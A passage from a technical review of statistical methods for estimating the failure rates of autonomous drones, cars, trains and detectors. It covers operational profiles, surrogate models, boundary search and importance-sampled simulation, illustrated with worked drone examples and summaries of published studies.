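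Jang found weights between 0.12 and 0.46 for each city's own crashes, so every city's estimate relied more on the shared average. When Jang left out one city at a time, partial pooling also predicted much better than no pooling, but a model without pooling is easy to beat in this test because it has only its prior for a city it has never seen. Jang also built a measure of similarity between cities, so that each city's estimate would draw most on data from cities with similar streets and traffic, but calculated that the benefit would be detectable only with about twelve cities.

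Sharing evidence between conditions can be dangerous when one of them really is different. Suppose the drone's engineers treat all twelve conditions as members of the shared population from earlier, in which failure rates scatter around 5%. The expected failure rate in strong wind with fog at dusk falls from 18.2% to 10%, and in each clean condition it falls from 1.9% to 1.4%. A mission with a tenth of its flights in the hard condition then has an expected failure rate of 2.3% instead of 3.5%. If the cameras fail in a way that occurs only when wind, fog and dusk combine, clean flights in other conditions are no reason to lower the estimate for that combination.

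Dependence between the five accident rates also affects the spread of their average. Popov links the rates with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one with a chosen degree of correlation. With a fixed profile, a correlation of 0.9 leaves the expected rate unchanged but roughly doubles the standard deviation of the average, from about 0.8 to 1.6 accidents per 1,000 miles, because the rates tend to be high together or low together. He considers it premature to use such correlations in practice because nobody has a credible procedure for choosing them.

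### Estimating the profile

A usage log with few entries supports many different profiles. For systems of language-model agents, *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses an imprecise Dirichlet model, which replaces the single prior for the profile with a set of priors. The assessor chooses only their total weight *s*, measured in imaginary log entries, and lets that weight fall on any of the conditions. If *m_c* of the *M* entries in the log belong to condition *c*, its expected share lies in the range

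$$\frac{m_c}{M+s} \le w_c \le \frac{m_c+s}{M+s}$$

Suppose 2 of an operator's 20 logged jobs were in strong wind with fog at dusk, and *s* is 2. The share of such jobs is then between 9% and 18%, which puts the drone's expected failure rate between 3.4% and 4.9%. With 20 such jobs out of 200, the expected failure rate is between 3.5% and 3.7%. A condition absent from the 20-job log could still have a share of up to 9%, so the assessor cannot drop it from the average.

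Wiesbrock uses an image classifier to show how much the mix of inputs affects measured accuracy. The classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who shows it 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who shows it 900 dogs and 100 cats measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have got this figure by reweighting their cat and dog results to match that ratio.

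Reweighting is harder for a train or a car because nobody has statistics for every combination of weather, light, track and traffic. The drone's operator might know that 20% of jobs have fog, 20% have strong wind and 25% take place at dusk. If these conditions were independent, all three would occur together on 1% of jobs. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, and the expected failure rate anywhere from 1.9% to 5.2%.

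Wiesbrock therefore proposes a "probabilistically extended ontology". An ontology is a structured catalogue of the things that can occur in the envelope and their properties. Engineers add how often each property occurs and simple functions that describe how one property affects another. An algorithm then calculates a probability for every combination, so the engineers don't have to fill in and maintain enormous tables. His main example is automatic train operation, where tight curves occur on regional lines but not on high-speed ones, so the probability of a tight curve in the model has to depend on the type of line.

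Engineers can use the resulting probabilities to draw representative test cases or to reweight tests they have already run. Wiesbrock warns that reweighting changes the statistical significance of the results. If a mission depends heavily on a condition in which the drone has flown only 20 times, reweighting cannot make up for the missing flights.

Even with a perfect profile, the weighted average can hide unequal treatment. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train is allowed to miss at most 1 in 100 million people on the track. Its system misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 1 in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, even though the system misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. He argues that the system should have to meet the limit for each group separately, with the other conditions weighted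 by how often they occur for that group.

### A pedestrian detector in different weather

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) applies the approach to single components, such as the software that finds people in a car's camera images. It divides the envelope into situations and keeps a separate success rate for each. The rates are recorded in subjective logic, a notation that represents belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately and corresponds to the Beta and Dirichlet distributions used above. When the situation is uncertain, the method divides the evidence among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, a failure when the weather is 80% likely to be rainy and 20% likely to be dry adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain record and 0.2 to the dry one.

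The first simulation covered 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates converged on the true rates and remained less certain for rare situations, as they should when all the method's assumptions hold.

The more informative test ran YOLOv12, an object detector, on 10,000 road images from the public dataset BDD100K. Each person in an image counted as one trial.

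| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

A detector that found 65% of people in every situation would have about a 1 in 18,000 chance of finding 5 or fewer out of 22. Fog at dawn or dusk therefore looks much harder, although detections in the same image are not fully independent because the people share the same fog. With different priors, the estimate for fog ranged from 22% to 28%, while the estimate for clear days barely changed.

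Herd and colleagues also combined the rates for the separate situations into an overall success rate. It equals the pooled rate but has about 21 times as much uncertainty in subjective logic's measure, which corresponds to an interval four or five times as wide. They take this as evidence that the pooled figure is overconfident. This is doubtful for the dataset's own mix of weather, because splitting a random sample by weather and weighting the parts by their shares of the sample gives the same estimate with the same sampling error. Most of the extra uncertainty seems to come from giving each situation its own vague prior, which adds up when there are many situations. The separate rates are more useful, because engineers can apply them to a different mix of weather or decide to keep the car out of fog.

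Mislabelled conditions can badly distort estimates for rare conditions. Herd and colleagues relabelled some clear-day results as other conditions and judged the method robust to moderate errors. But the clear-day images contain 4,242 people, while those in fog at dawn or dusk contain only 22. If just 1% of the clear-day results were mislabelled as fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated share of people detected in that fog would rise from 25% to 51%, and the estimate would also look more certain.

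### Choosing the cells

Wiesbrock's criterion, a roughly equal failure rate throughout each cell, does not specify which features should define the cells. *More Agents, More Reliable?* recommends features that predict difficulty. For a camera, fog and low light are better choices than the day of the week. The vehicle or its operator must also be able to tell which cell it is in, or it will assign records to the wrong cell.

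Finer cells are more likely to be uniform, but each has less data. Splitting the drone's clean conditions in half, as before, also raises their expected failure rate from 1.9% to 3.7%, because each new cell starts with its own uniform prior, which has a mean failure rate of 50%. The number of cells also multiplies quickly as engineers add factors, which Herd and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of their method. Partial pooling reduces the problem by replacing separate vague priors with a shared one.

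*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) divides a simulated driverless car's operating conditions into 200 cells and estimates the failure rate in each as 1/(2 + *t*) after *t* clean tests. If 1.8 million clean tests were spread evenly over 200 equally common cells, the estimated overall failure rate would be about 1 in 9,000, compared with about 1 in 1.8 million if there were only one cell.

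Haensel and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of tests between cells. The weighted average is lowest when 2 + *t* is proportional to the square root of each cell's share of use, so a condition that is four times as common should get about twice as many tests. In their simulation, the cars gradually moved from one city to another with a different street pattern, and the estimated risk rose as they met conditions that had been tested only a few times. Adding a fixed number of tests in each round reduced the risk but could not guarantee that it stayed below the limit, so they added a rule that orders more tests whenever the estimate exceeds the limit. This works only if the new tests pass, because the formula does not account for failures.

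The calculation also assumes that every input in a cell is equally likely to cause a failure. Suppose the cell for strong wind on a clear day includes steady wind, in which the drone fails on 0.5% of flights, and gusty wind, in which it fails on 12%. If 90% of the test flights had steady wind, the failure rate in testing would be 1.65%, and the drone would have a 44% chance of completing 50 flights without a failure. On a mission where half the flights in this cell have gusty wind, it would fail on 6.25% of them. Weighting the cells correctly would not reveal the problem, because the mix of steady and gusty wind has changed within one cell.

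Herd and colleagues give the example of pedestrians in dark clothing, whom a detector may miss more often at night. A cell labelled "night" would combine them with people who are easier to see. With few failures, a statistical test is unlikely to detect such differences, so engineers have to look for them by examining near misses and drawing on what they know about the sensors. Recording details such as gust speed on every flight, even when no cell uses them yet, lets engineers redraw the cells later without repeating the tests.

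## Inferring behaviour in conditions that were never tested

Drones fly at specific wind speeds, such as 9 or 11 metres per second, rather than in a category such as "moderate wind". A company that has tested a drone at 8 and 12 m/s has some evidence about 10 m/s, provided the drone's behaviour doesn't change sharply in between. Every inference from tested to untested conditions depends on an assumption like this. Dividing the envelope into cells relies on a crude version, in which the failure rate is constant within a cell and can jump at the edge. A surrogate model, a quick-to-run statistical model fitted to the test results, is usually built on the assumption that a test becomes gradually less informative as conditions move away from it.

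### Predicting the effect of wind

The most common surrogate in this work is the Gaussian process. Suppose the drone again has to stay at least 5 metres from the bridge. It met this rule with a margin of 4 metres on a flight in 8 m/s wind and 3 metres on a flight in 12 m/s wind. The engineers want the probability that the margin in 10 m/s wind is negative. To keep the arithmetic short, assume every flight in the same wind has the same margin.

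The engineers first describe what they expected before flying. Here they expect a margin of zero on average at any wind speed, with a standard deviation *s* of 3 metres, so a pass and a failure are equally likely. They then choose a similarity function, or kernel, which gives the covariance between the margins at two wind speeds. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use

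$$k(w,w') = s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{|w-w'|}{\ell}\right)$$

where ℓ is the length scale. The correlation between two margins falls to 37% when the wind speeds are one length scale apart. If ℓ is 5 m/s, the margin at 10 m/s has a correlation of 0.67 with each tested margin, and the two tested margins have a correlation of 0.45 with each other.

The prediction at a new point *x* is a weighted sum of the test results *y*, with its own variance:

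$$\mu(x)=k(x,X)K^{-1}y, \qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k(x,X)K^{-1}k(X,x)$$

*X* is the list of tested points and *K* is the table of covariances between them. In this example each flight gets a weight of 0.67/(1 + 0.45), or 0.46. The weights are below 0.67 because the two flights partly repeat each other's information. The predicted margin is 0.46 × (4 + 3), or 3.2 metres, and its standard deviation falls from 3 metres to 1.85. The probability of failure is the area of a bell curve with that mean and spread that lies below zero:

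$$\Pr(\text{failure at } x)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right)=\Phi(-1.75)\approx 4\%$$

This 4% describes the engineers' uncertainty about one fixed margin, not the share of flights at 10 m/s that would fail. Real margins vary between flights in the same wind, so *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) adds a noise term to *K*, which stops the model from treating a single result as exact.

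### How the length scale changes the answer

With the same two flights, different length scales give very different probabilities of failure:

| Length scale | At 10 m/s, between the tests | At 16 m/s, beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 19% | 45% |
| 5 m/s | 4% | 31% |
| 20 m/s | 0.01% | 8% |

Tu and colleagues choose the length scale that makes the observed results most probable. Two flights are far too few to choose it reliably. A length scale of 20 m/s makes the drone's two margins only 2.4 times as probable as a length scale of 2 m/s does, but the predicted chances of failure at 10 m/s differ by a factor of more than 1,600. An engineer who picked the best-fitting of the three length scales would report a 0.01% chance of failure. One who gave all three equal probability before seeing the data, then averaged their predictions using the updated probabilities, would report about 5%. Tu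 and colleagues reduce the problem by running 200 exploratory tests before they first fit the length scale.

The model also has no built-in assumption that strong wind is harder than light wind. With a length scale of 5 m/s, it gives a 25% chance of failure at 4 m/s, a gentle breeze, because nobody has tested there. Engineers can add this assumption by replacing the starting expectation of zero with a margin that shrinks as the wind rises, but the prediction then depends on that trend too.

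### Choosing the next test

A surrogate can also help the engineers choose the next flight. To find where the drone stops passing, they should test where the predicted margin is close to zero and the uncertainty is large. Tu and colleagues use a rule called Straddle, which scores each candidate for the drone as 0.5σ − |μ|. With a length scale of 5 m/s, the scores are −2.3 at 10 m/s, about zero at 16 m/s and +0.9 at 20 m/s, so of these three the engineers would test 20 m/s next.

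The failure probability for a whole mission also depends on how often each wind speed occurs. One of Moss and colleagues' rules multiplies the uncertainty at each wind speed by that frequency, which it takes from the operational profile. The uncertainty at 20 m/s is 1.6 times that at 10 m/s, so the rule gives priority to testing at 10 m/s if those winds are more than 1.6 times as common as winds of 20 m/s. The profile's influence fades as testing goes on, and the search eventually reaches rare conditions too.

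Moss and colleagues alternate between this rule and two others, one that refines the predicted boundary and one that samples likely failures. They compared the combination with four simple ways of choosing 999 tests on three artificial problems with known answers. On two of them, the combination's estimate of the failure probability was within 1% of the truth, while the simple methods were off by 17% to 58%. On the third, an evenly spaced grid did almost as well.

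In a separate experiment with 90 tests and two disconnected failure regions, refining the boundary alone gave an error of 94%. Exploration alone gave 4.4%, and all three rules together gave 3.6%. A search that concentrates on the first boundary it finds can overlook another failure region.

Moss and colleagues then tested a neural network that finds runways in camera images in a flight simulator, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 tests, but most of those tests were in conditions chosen because failure seemed likely. Weighting by the assumed operational profile gave an estimated failure probability of 0.58%. At that rate, random sampling from the profile would have produced only about 6 failures in 999 tests. Moss and colleagues caution that the exact figure depends heavily on the profile.

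The 0.58% figure also leaves out the surrogate's uncertainty. For a system that always responds the same way to the same input, the method labels every point on a fine grid as a pass or a failure, even where the surrogate gives a 49% or 51% chance of failure. *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) addresses this by deriving credible intervals for the failure probability from a Gaussian process. Its method can also select several tests at a time.

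Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, criticise the common practice of using one set of runs to train the surrogate and another to estimate the failure probability. Their method uses every run for both. It always keeps some chance of testing any point in the envelope, because an earlier Gaussian-process method could miss isolated failure regions when its first tests were too similar. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value as tests accumulate, but with a budget of a few hundred runs the method could still miss a small failure region.

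### Searching for the boundary itself

Test engineers often want to know where behaviour changes, regardless of the overall probability. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, an earlier boundary search for unmanned vehicles, searches for simulation runs with similar conditions but different outcomes, and also explores conditions that few runs have covered. Its developers tried it on an underwater vehicle's mission in which 18 elements could vary, including the start time, the positions of obstacles and the time window for sending data. Each run had one of four outcomes, depending on whether the vehicle completed its mission and whether it obeyed the safety rules.

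The developers compared 883,000 valid runs chosen by the search with 850,000 spread evenly. The chosen runs were about 10% closer to a boundary on average, a modest gain for so many runs, and at least 50% more of them lay on the rarer kinds of boundary. Individual pairs of runs were more useful. In one pair, a shorter window for sending data made the vehicle give up on a blocked route sooner. This left it enough power to finish the mission, but it later had to cut through a forbidden zone to get home.

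In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) vary one measured quantity at a time to estimate where a driving program's behaviour changes. In one simulated test, two parked cars leave a gap that narrows over 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. At each width they estimate the probability that the program tries to pass and the probability that it passes without contact. They run the test three times at each width because identical settings don't reproduce a run exactly.

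Bulat and colleagues class a width as blocked if it leaves too little room for the car's body, its mirrors and a safety clearance. On the four blocked widths, the program TFv6 stopped in all 12 runs, and the program BridgeDrive hit the parked cars in all 12. A third program drove through the widest of the four (2.07 metres) without contact in all three runs, so that gap was tight but passable. The researchers place a boundary where the fitted probability crosses one half. If all the failures lie on one side of all the passes, they report only the two neighbouring widths between which the outcome changed. If the probability never crosses one half, they report no boundary, to avoid extrapolating beyond the tested range.

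Engineers may learn little about one kind of situation from a boundary found in another. Bulat and colleagues found that programs that reliably stopped at a blocked gap still rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic. Another of their tests keeps the geometry fixed and varies the roadside object among 14 alternatives. These objects have no obvious order or distance between them, as wind speeds do, so an engineer predicting the response to a fifteenth object would first have to decide which of the others it resembles.

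Litton, Drusinsky and Michael (2024), in *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems*, search for behaviour on both sides of the boundary and train a classifier on it. They propose using the classifier to evaluate the vehicle before it enters service and to monitor it afterwards.

### Extending each test to its close neighbours

A camera image contains far too many numbers for a surrogate like the one for wind speed. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) generalise only from a tested image to others that are almost identical. They rely on earlier research that found a minimum distance between pictures of different kinds of object in image collections. An image that differs from a picture of a pipe by less than half that distance, *r*, should therefore still count as a picture of a pipe.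 The distance *r* is typically three to seven times as large as the small changes that researchers use to test robustness.

Zhao and colleagues divide the inputs into cells smaller than *r* and try the classifier on random points in each cell. They then weight each cell's error rate by its share of real use, as for the drone's missions, but with tens of thousands of tiny cells. They first applied the method to three artificial datasets of points on a square:

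| Dataset | Error on ordinary test data | Estimate from cells | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

These bounds are hard to believe. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data are a random sample of real use, in which case the ordinary test error already estimates the same quantity as the cells. For the sparse dataset, the test error is almost ten times the estimate from the cells, likely because many cells contain no data. In those cells the method treats the classifier's most frequent answer as correct, so a consistent mistake counts as a success. The gap is much smaller for the dense dataset, which fits this explanation. The method also treats errors in the cell estimates as independent, so they largely cancel out and leave a very narrow bound.

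Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that has to recognise six objects in a tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. They compressed each image from almost 200,000 numbers to eight to estimate the operational profile, and checked the classifier's robustness around a random sample of images. The profile was fairly flat, so weighting by it made little difference to the estimate. On two standard image collections, checking robustness around individual images revealed weaknesses that ordinary test error did not show.

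Such neighbourhoods are tiny. They can show that a little camera noise won't make the classifier mistake a pipe for a barrel, but murky water changes an image far more than that, so engineers still need images taken in it.

### When a surrogate is confidently wrong

The evidence from each test weakens quickly as the number of conditions grows. Suppose similarity is the product of one exponential kernel for each condition. A test that differs from the new situation by a tenth of a length scale in one condition has a correlation of 0.90 with it, but only 0.17 if it differs by that much in 18 conditions. On an artificial problem with two inputs, the search in the Range Adversarial Planning Tool converged in under 1,000 runs, but with three it needed more than 10,000 to cover 90% of the boundaries. *AutoODD* (2025) adds that a Gaussian process with many inputs often finds several "equally promising"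 directions to search and provides little basis for choosing between them.

High dimensions tend to make a surrogate's predictions visibly uncertain. Abrupt changes in behaviour are more dangerous because the surrogate can give a wrong prediction with little uncertainty. Suppose the drone completes a third flight, at 16 m/s, with a margin of 3 metres, and the engineers use a length scale of 20 m/s. The predicted chance of failure at 14 m/s is then about 0.08%. But the drone's software might switch at 13 m/s to a different way of handling gusts, causing the drone to hit the bridge in any wind between 13 and 15 m/s. The Straddle rule would make the mistake harder to discover, because it would select calm air or a 20 m/s gale for testing before 14 m/s.

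The behaviour of learned components can change abruptly in this way, so a single length scale may not suit the whole envelope. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (Gaymann, 2026) fits one surrogate to the whole range and others to the area near the predicted boundary. This can refine a boundary that the first model has roughly located, but an engineer still has to find the failure region.

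Tu and colleagues measured how often a surrogate's predictions were wrong. They gave their method, GUARD, 1,000 simulated tests in each of ten driving scenarios with five variable quantities, such as another vehicle's speed. A run passed if the car stayed at least a metre from any collision. GUARD labelled a setting as a pass or a failure if it gave that outcome a probability of at least 70%, and as unknown otherwise.

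GUARD labelled 94% of the settings, and 5.9% of its predicted passes were failures. It identified only 59% of all failing settings. If every setting were equally common, a company that operated wherever GUARD predicted a pass would see failures in about 6% of situations, which is more than the drone's customer would accept.

The choice of kernel affected these errors and how many settings the surrogate labelled. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) uses a squared-exponential kernel, which assumes very smooth changes. When Tu and colleagues tried that kernel with one length scale for all five quantities, it labelled 96% of settings, but 10.6% of its predicted passes were wrong. A kernel that allows rougher changes labelled 87% of settings, and 6.2% of its predicted passes were wrong.

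Even these error rates may be too low. To check the predictions, Tu and colleagues simulated a fine grid of settings and filled the gaps by linear interpolation. A narrow failure region between grid points would therefore be missing from both the surrogate and the results used to check it.

Engineers can check a surrogate without assuming smoothness by testing new conditions drawn at random from the operational profile, within the region where the surrogate predicts passes. As before, 59 independent flights without a failure would give 95% confidence that the drone fails on at most 5% of flights in that region, however abruptly its behaviour changes. A system that failed on 5.9% of flights there would have a 3% chance of passing this check. The engineers must choose these flights separately from the search, because tests selected for being close to a boundary are not a random sample of the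 conditions the operator will meet.

### What coverage adds to a probability

Moss and colleagues measure coverage partly by the average distance from points on a grid to the nearest test. On one of their artificial problems, evenly spaced tests scored 0.77 and the adaptive search scored 0.64, but the failure probability estimated from the evenly spaced tests was off by 58%, compared with 0.7% for the adaptive search. The surrogate fitted to the evenly spaced tests was right about 99% of the space, but its mistakes were in the small part that most affected the failure probability.

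Other measures concentrate on difficult cases. *ScenePilot* (2026) looks at scenarios that a self-driving system can't handle even though a safe response is physically possible, and scores how much of that range its tests reach. In simulations of a driver running a red light, its search scored 0.21, while two simpler versions scored less than 0.10. A higher score means that the tests found a wider variety of failures for developers to fix, but it doesn't account for how often drivers run red lights in that way.

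Combinatorial testing covers interactions between conditions. In pairwise testing, every pair of settings appears in at least one test, and in 3-way testing, every set of three does. This can find many faults with few tests if most faults need only two or three conditions to occur together. Tu and colleagues also used such tests to predict the results of untested combinations, assuming that combinations that share a pair or triple of settings have the same result. About 18% of the passes predicted from pairs were wrong, as were 21% of those predicted from triples, because the assumption ignores the other conditions and requires engineers to divide continuous quantities into steps.

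A designed experiment, in which engineers plan the combinations of conditions in advance, can still make a later probability more reliable. Spreading tests across the envelope leaves fewer large gaps for a surrogate to fill. Varying several factors together lets engineers estimate how the factors interact, which the drone company could not have done by changing one factor at a time from a calm, clear day. To get a probability from the results, engineers also need an operational profile and a statistical model.

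For the drone, six flights can cover every pair of settings drawn from three wind strengths, day or dusk, and clear air or fog. A six-flight plan with 100% pairwise coverage may or may not include strong wind with fog at dusk. Covering every triple takes twelve flights, one in each condition. Even then, if the drone fails on 15% of flights in strong wind with fog at dusk, it has an 85% chance of passing the single flight there.

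## Estimating rare failures with simulation

Twenty flights were enough to show that the drone often fails in strong wind with fog at dusk. A failure that happens once in a million flights would probably never appear in a test programme, so engineers look for it in a simulator. Simulated flights are cheap and endanger nobody, but engineers may still be unable to run enough of them to estimate such a low failure rate.

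Plain random simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, draws each flight's conditions from the operational profile and counts the failures. After *N* flights, the typical error in the estimated failure probability, as a fraction of the true value θ, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\theta}{N\theta}}$$

When the failure probability θ is small, the relative standard error of the estimate is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, which means simulating 100 million flights if one flight in a million fails. If each flight took a minute to compute, one processor would need 190 years and a thousand would need ten weeks. The engineers would have to repeat the simulations whenever the software changed.

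### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling reduces this cost by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than in real use, then giving each failure a smaller weight to compensate. The failure probability is still the integral of *I*(*x*)*Op*(*x*), where *I*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails in situation *x* and *Op*(*x*) is the operational profile. If the simulator draws situations from a different distribution *q*(*x*), multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) gives

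$$\theta=\int I(x)\,\frac{Op(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,w(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{Op(x)}{q(x)}$$

A failure in a situation that comes up 500 times too often counts as 1/500 of a failure.

Suppose the simulated drone hits the bridge only when a violent gust coincides with a sensor dropout. Each happens independently on 1 in 1,000 flights, so the collision probability θ is one in a million. The engineers make each happen independently on half of the simulated flights, so about a quarter of flights end in a collision. To correct for the raised frequencies, they weight each collision by (0.001/0.5)², or four in a million. If 75 of 300 flights collide, the estimate is 75 × 0.000004 / 300, which is one in a million. Its typical error is about 10%, and ordinary simulation would need 100 million flights to match that.

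If the gust and the dropout happened on every flight, each flight would fail with a weight of exactly one in a million, and a single flight would give the correct failure probability. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that this ideal cannot be achieved, because constructing it requires already knowing the failure probability. Simulating only these flights would also prevent the engineers from discovering any other kind of failure.

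### Missing a way of failing

Suppose the drone also crashes on 5 in a million flights because low sun blinds its camera, and the engineers don't know this. They have made gusts and dropouts more common but not low sun, so there is a 99.85% chance that none of their 300 flights includes a low-sun crash. They would then report a failure probability of about one in a million with an error of 10%, although the true probability is six in a million.

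*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) states that importance sampling is unbiased provided the altered sampling leaves some chance of every situation in which the system could fail. The drone's engineers meet this condition, so their estimate would be right on average over endless repeats of the experiment. But that average depends on the roughly 1 experiment in 2,700 that would include a low-sun crash on a flight with no gust or dropout. Such a flight would have a weight of about 4 and raise the experiment's estimate above 1%. Nearly all the other experiments would give an estimate that is too low.

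Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that a simulation can underestimate the probability of failure without any sign of the error in the data. They consider a system that fails when a normally distributed input is either very high or very low. If the simulator concentrates on high values, the estimate converges to the probability of failure from high values alone, and the results vary so little that the estimate looks reliable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and describes it in estimates of how often a language model produces harmful text.

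Arief and colleagues address this by training a classifier that encloses the whole failure region, erring on the side of including too much, and then sampling around the most likely failure in each part of it. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability. The guarantee assumes that making a dangerous condition more extreme never makes it safe, which would be false for a drone that hits the bridge only in winds between 13 and 15 m/s.

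Engineers can also use an error bound that holds wherever the failures are. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops such bounds for a limited number of weighted runs and discusses older ones such as Hoeffding's inequality. For the drone's 300 flights, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about 30% on the failure probability. The original estimate was precise almost entirely because the engineers believed they knew what causes collisions. They could test that belief with ordinary simulated flights. If 600,000 of these produced no other kind of crash, the engineers could be 95% confident that such crashes happen on fewer than 5 in a million flights.

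### Learning where to sample

Engineers rarely know in advance which conditions to make more common. The cross-entropy method finds them in stages. It simulates a batch of ordinary flights, picks out the most dangerous 1%, and shifts the sampling towards conditions like those. The next batch is more dangerous, and the method repeats these steps until failures are common. The method needs a measure of danger that varies smoothly enough to guide the search, such as the smallest distance from the bridge. A surrogate model can also guide the choice of conditions, as in Renganathan and Booth's method.

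If the drone can fail in several unrelated ways, the cross-entropy method may learn only some of them. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the method's estimates are less stable in such cases. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of sampling distributions instead of a single one, and reports accurate estimates in numerical examples with failure probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

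Splitting leaves the conditions unchanged and divides the path to failure into steps. Suppose 1 in 100 simulated flights comes within 5 metres of the bridge, 1 in 100 of those comes within 2 metres, and 1 in 100 of those hits it. The simulator saves each flight that reaches 5 metres and continues it many times with different random gusts, then does the same at 2 metres. Multiplying the three fractions gives a collision probability of one in a million. If the three estimates are independent, about 30,000 runs per step give an error of 10%, for a total of 90,000 runs instead of 100 million. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting can also underestimate the failure probability with no sign that the estimate is wrong. If nearly all the saved flights came close because of gusts, continuing them will reveal little about collisions caused by low sun.

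### Finding failures is a different task

Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues also treat searching and estimating as separate techniques in their textbook *Algorithms for Validation*. Only estimation needs the weights, because a search can use any method that produces a crash, and developers can fix the crash without knowing how often it would happen.

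*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two such searches on a commercial self-driving truck system. The searches found rare failures where plain simulation had found none, and the researchers then looked for a pattern of sensor noise common to those failures. Finding failures this way is useful to the truck's developers, but the number found depends on how strongly the search is steered toward failures. In Feng and colleagues' highway simulation, for example, the car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 deliberately dangerous runs. After weighting, the estimated crash probability was about 1.6 in 10 million, about 20,000 times lower.

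### Accelerated driving tests

In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to whole self-driving programs, including one with a camera-based neural network. They reconstructed about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California in simulation and added five other cars. Neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic controlled those cars, with random variation to give a range of driving styles. The researchers counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold, such as 0.22 seconds.

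The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain simulation, but it needed extra runs to learn where to sample. For a car that relied on laser sensors, the rarest danger studied had an estimated probability of about 20 in a million. The standard error was 8.9 in a million after 100,000 runs with the method and 14.1 in a million after 100,000 plain runs. However, the method had already used 500,000 runs to learn its sampling distribution, and using all 600,000 for plain simulation would have given a standard error of about 6 in a million.

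The method did better with the camera-based car, where learning took only 20,000 runs. But at all four danger thresholds tested on that car, the accelerated estimate was lower than the plain one, by as much as 56%. This may be due to chance, because the margins of error are wide and the four estimates share the same runs, but missed failures would also lower the accelerated estimate.

Feng and colleagues obtained much larger savings in 2023 by training the surrounding traffic. Their simulated drivers behave normally almost all the time. At critical moments, a neural network gives one of them some chance of making a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and the calculation weights the run to correct for this. Crashes are so rare that a network trained on all the data failed to learn, so the researchers discarded every time step in which no crash was close, which removed more than 99% of them.

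On a two-lane highway, the method needed about 91,000 runs of 400 metres to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while plain simulation needed 190 million. Across seven highway set-ups, it needed 940 to 2,300 times fewer runs than plain simulation. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one and 117 on the other. They calculated that plain testing would need more than 20 million. A variant that learned from its own increasingly hostile traffic caused more crashes during training but underestimated the crash rate. The simulations included mainly roads and moving vehicles, without weather or roadworks.

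*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, extends the approach to whole trips through a small test town. Its method gives each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle, and adjusts those chances until the simulated crashes resemble real crash statistics. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Because the researchers tuned the simulator to crash statistics, this agreement is weak evidence that it correctly predicts how people behave around a driverless car.

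The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), reports about 3,500 laps driven by Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. The program crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, or roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. This probably understates its crash rate, because the researchers gave it the exact positions of the vehicles around it, which ruled out sensor errors. The laps also revealed a fault that could leave the car stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle edged in, but only from a particular position relative to the car. Autoware's developers then fixed the fault.

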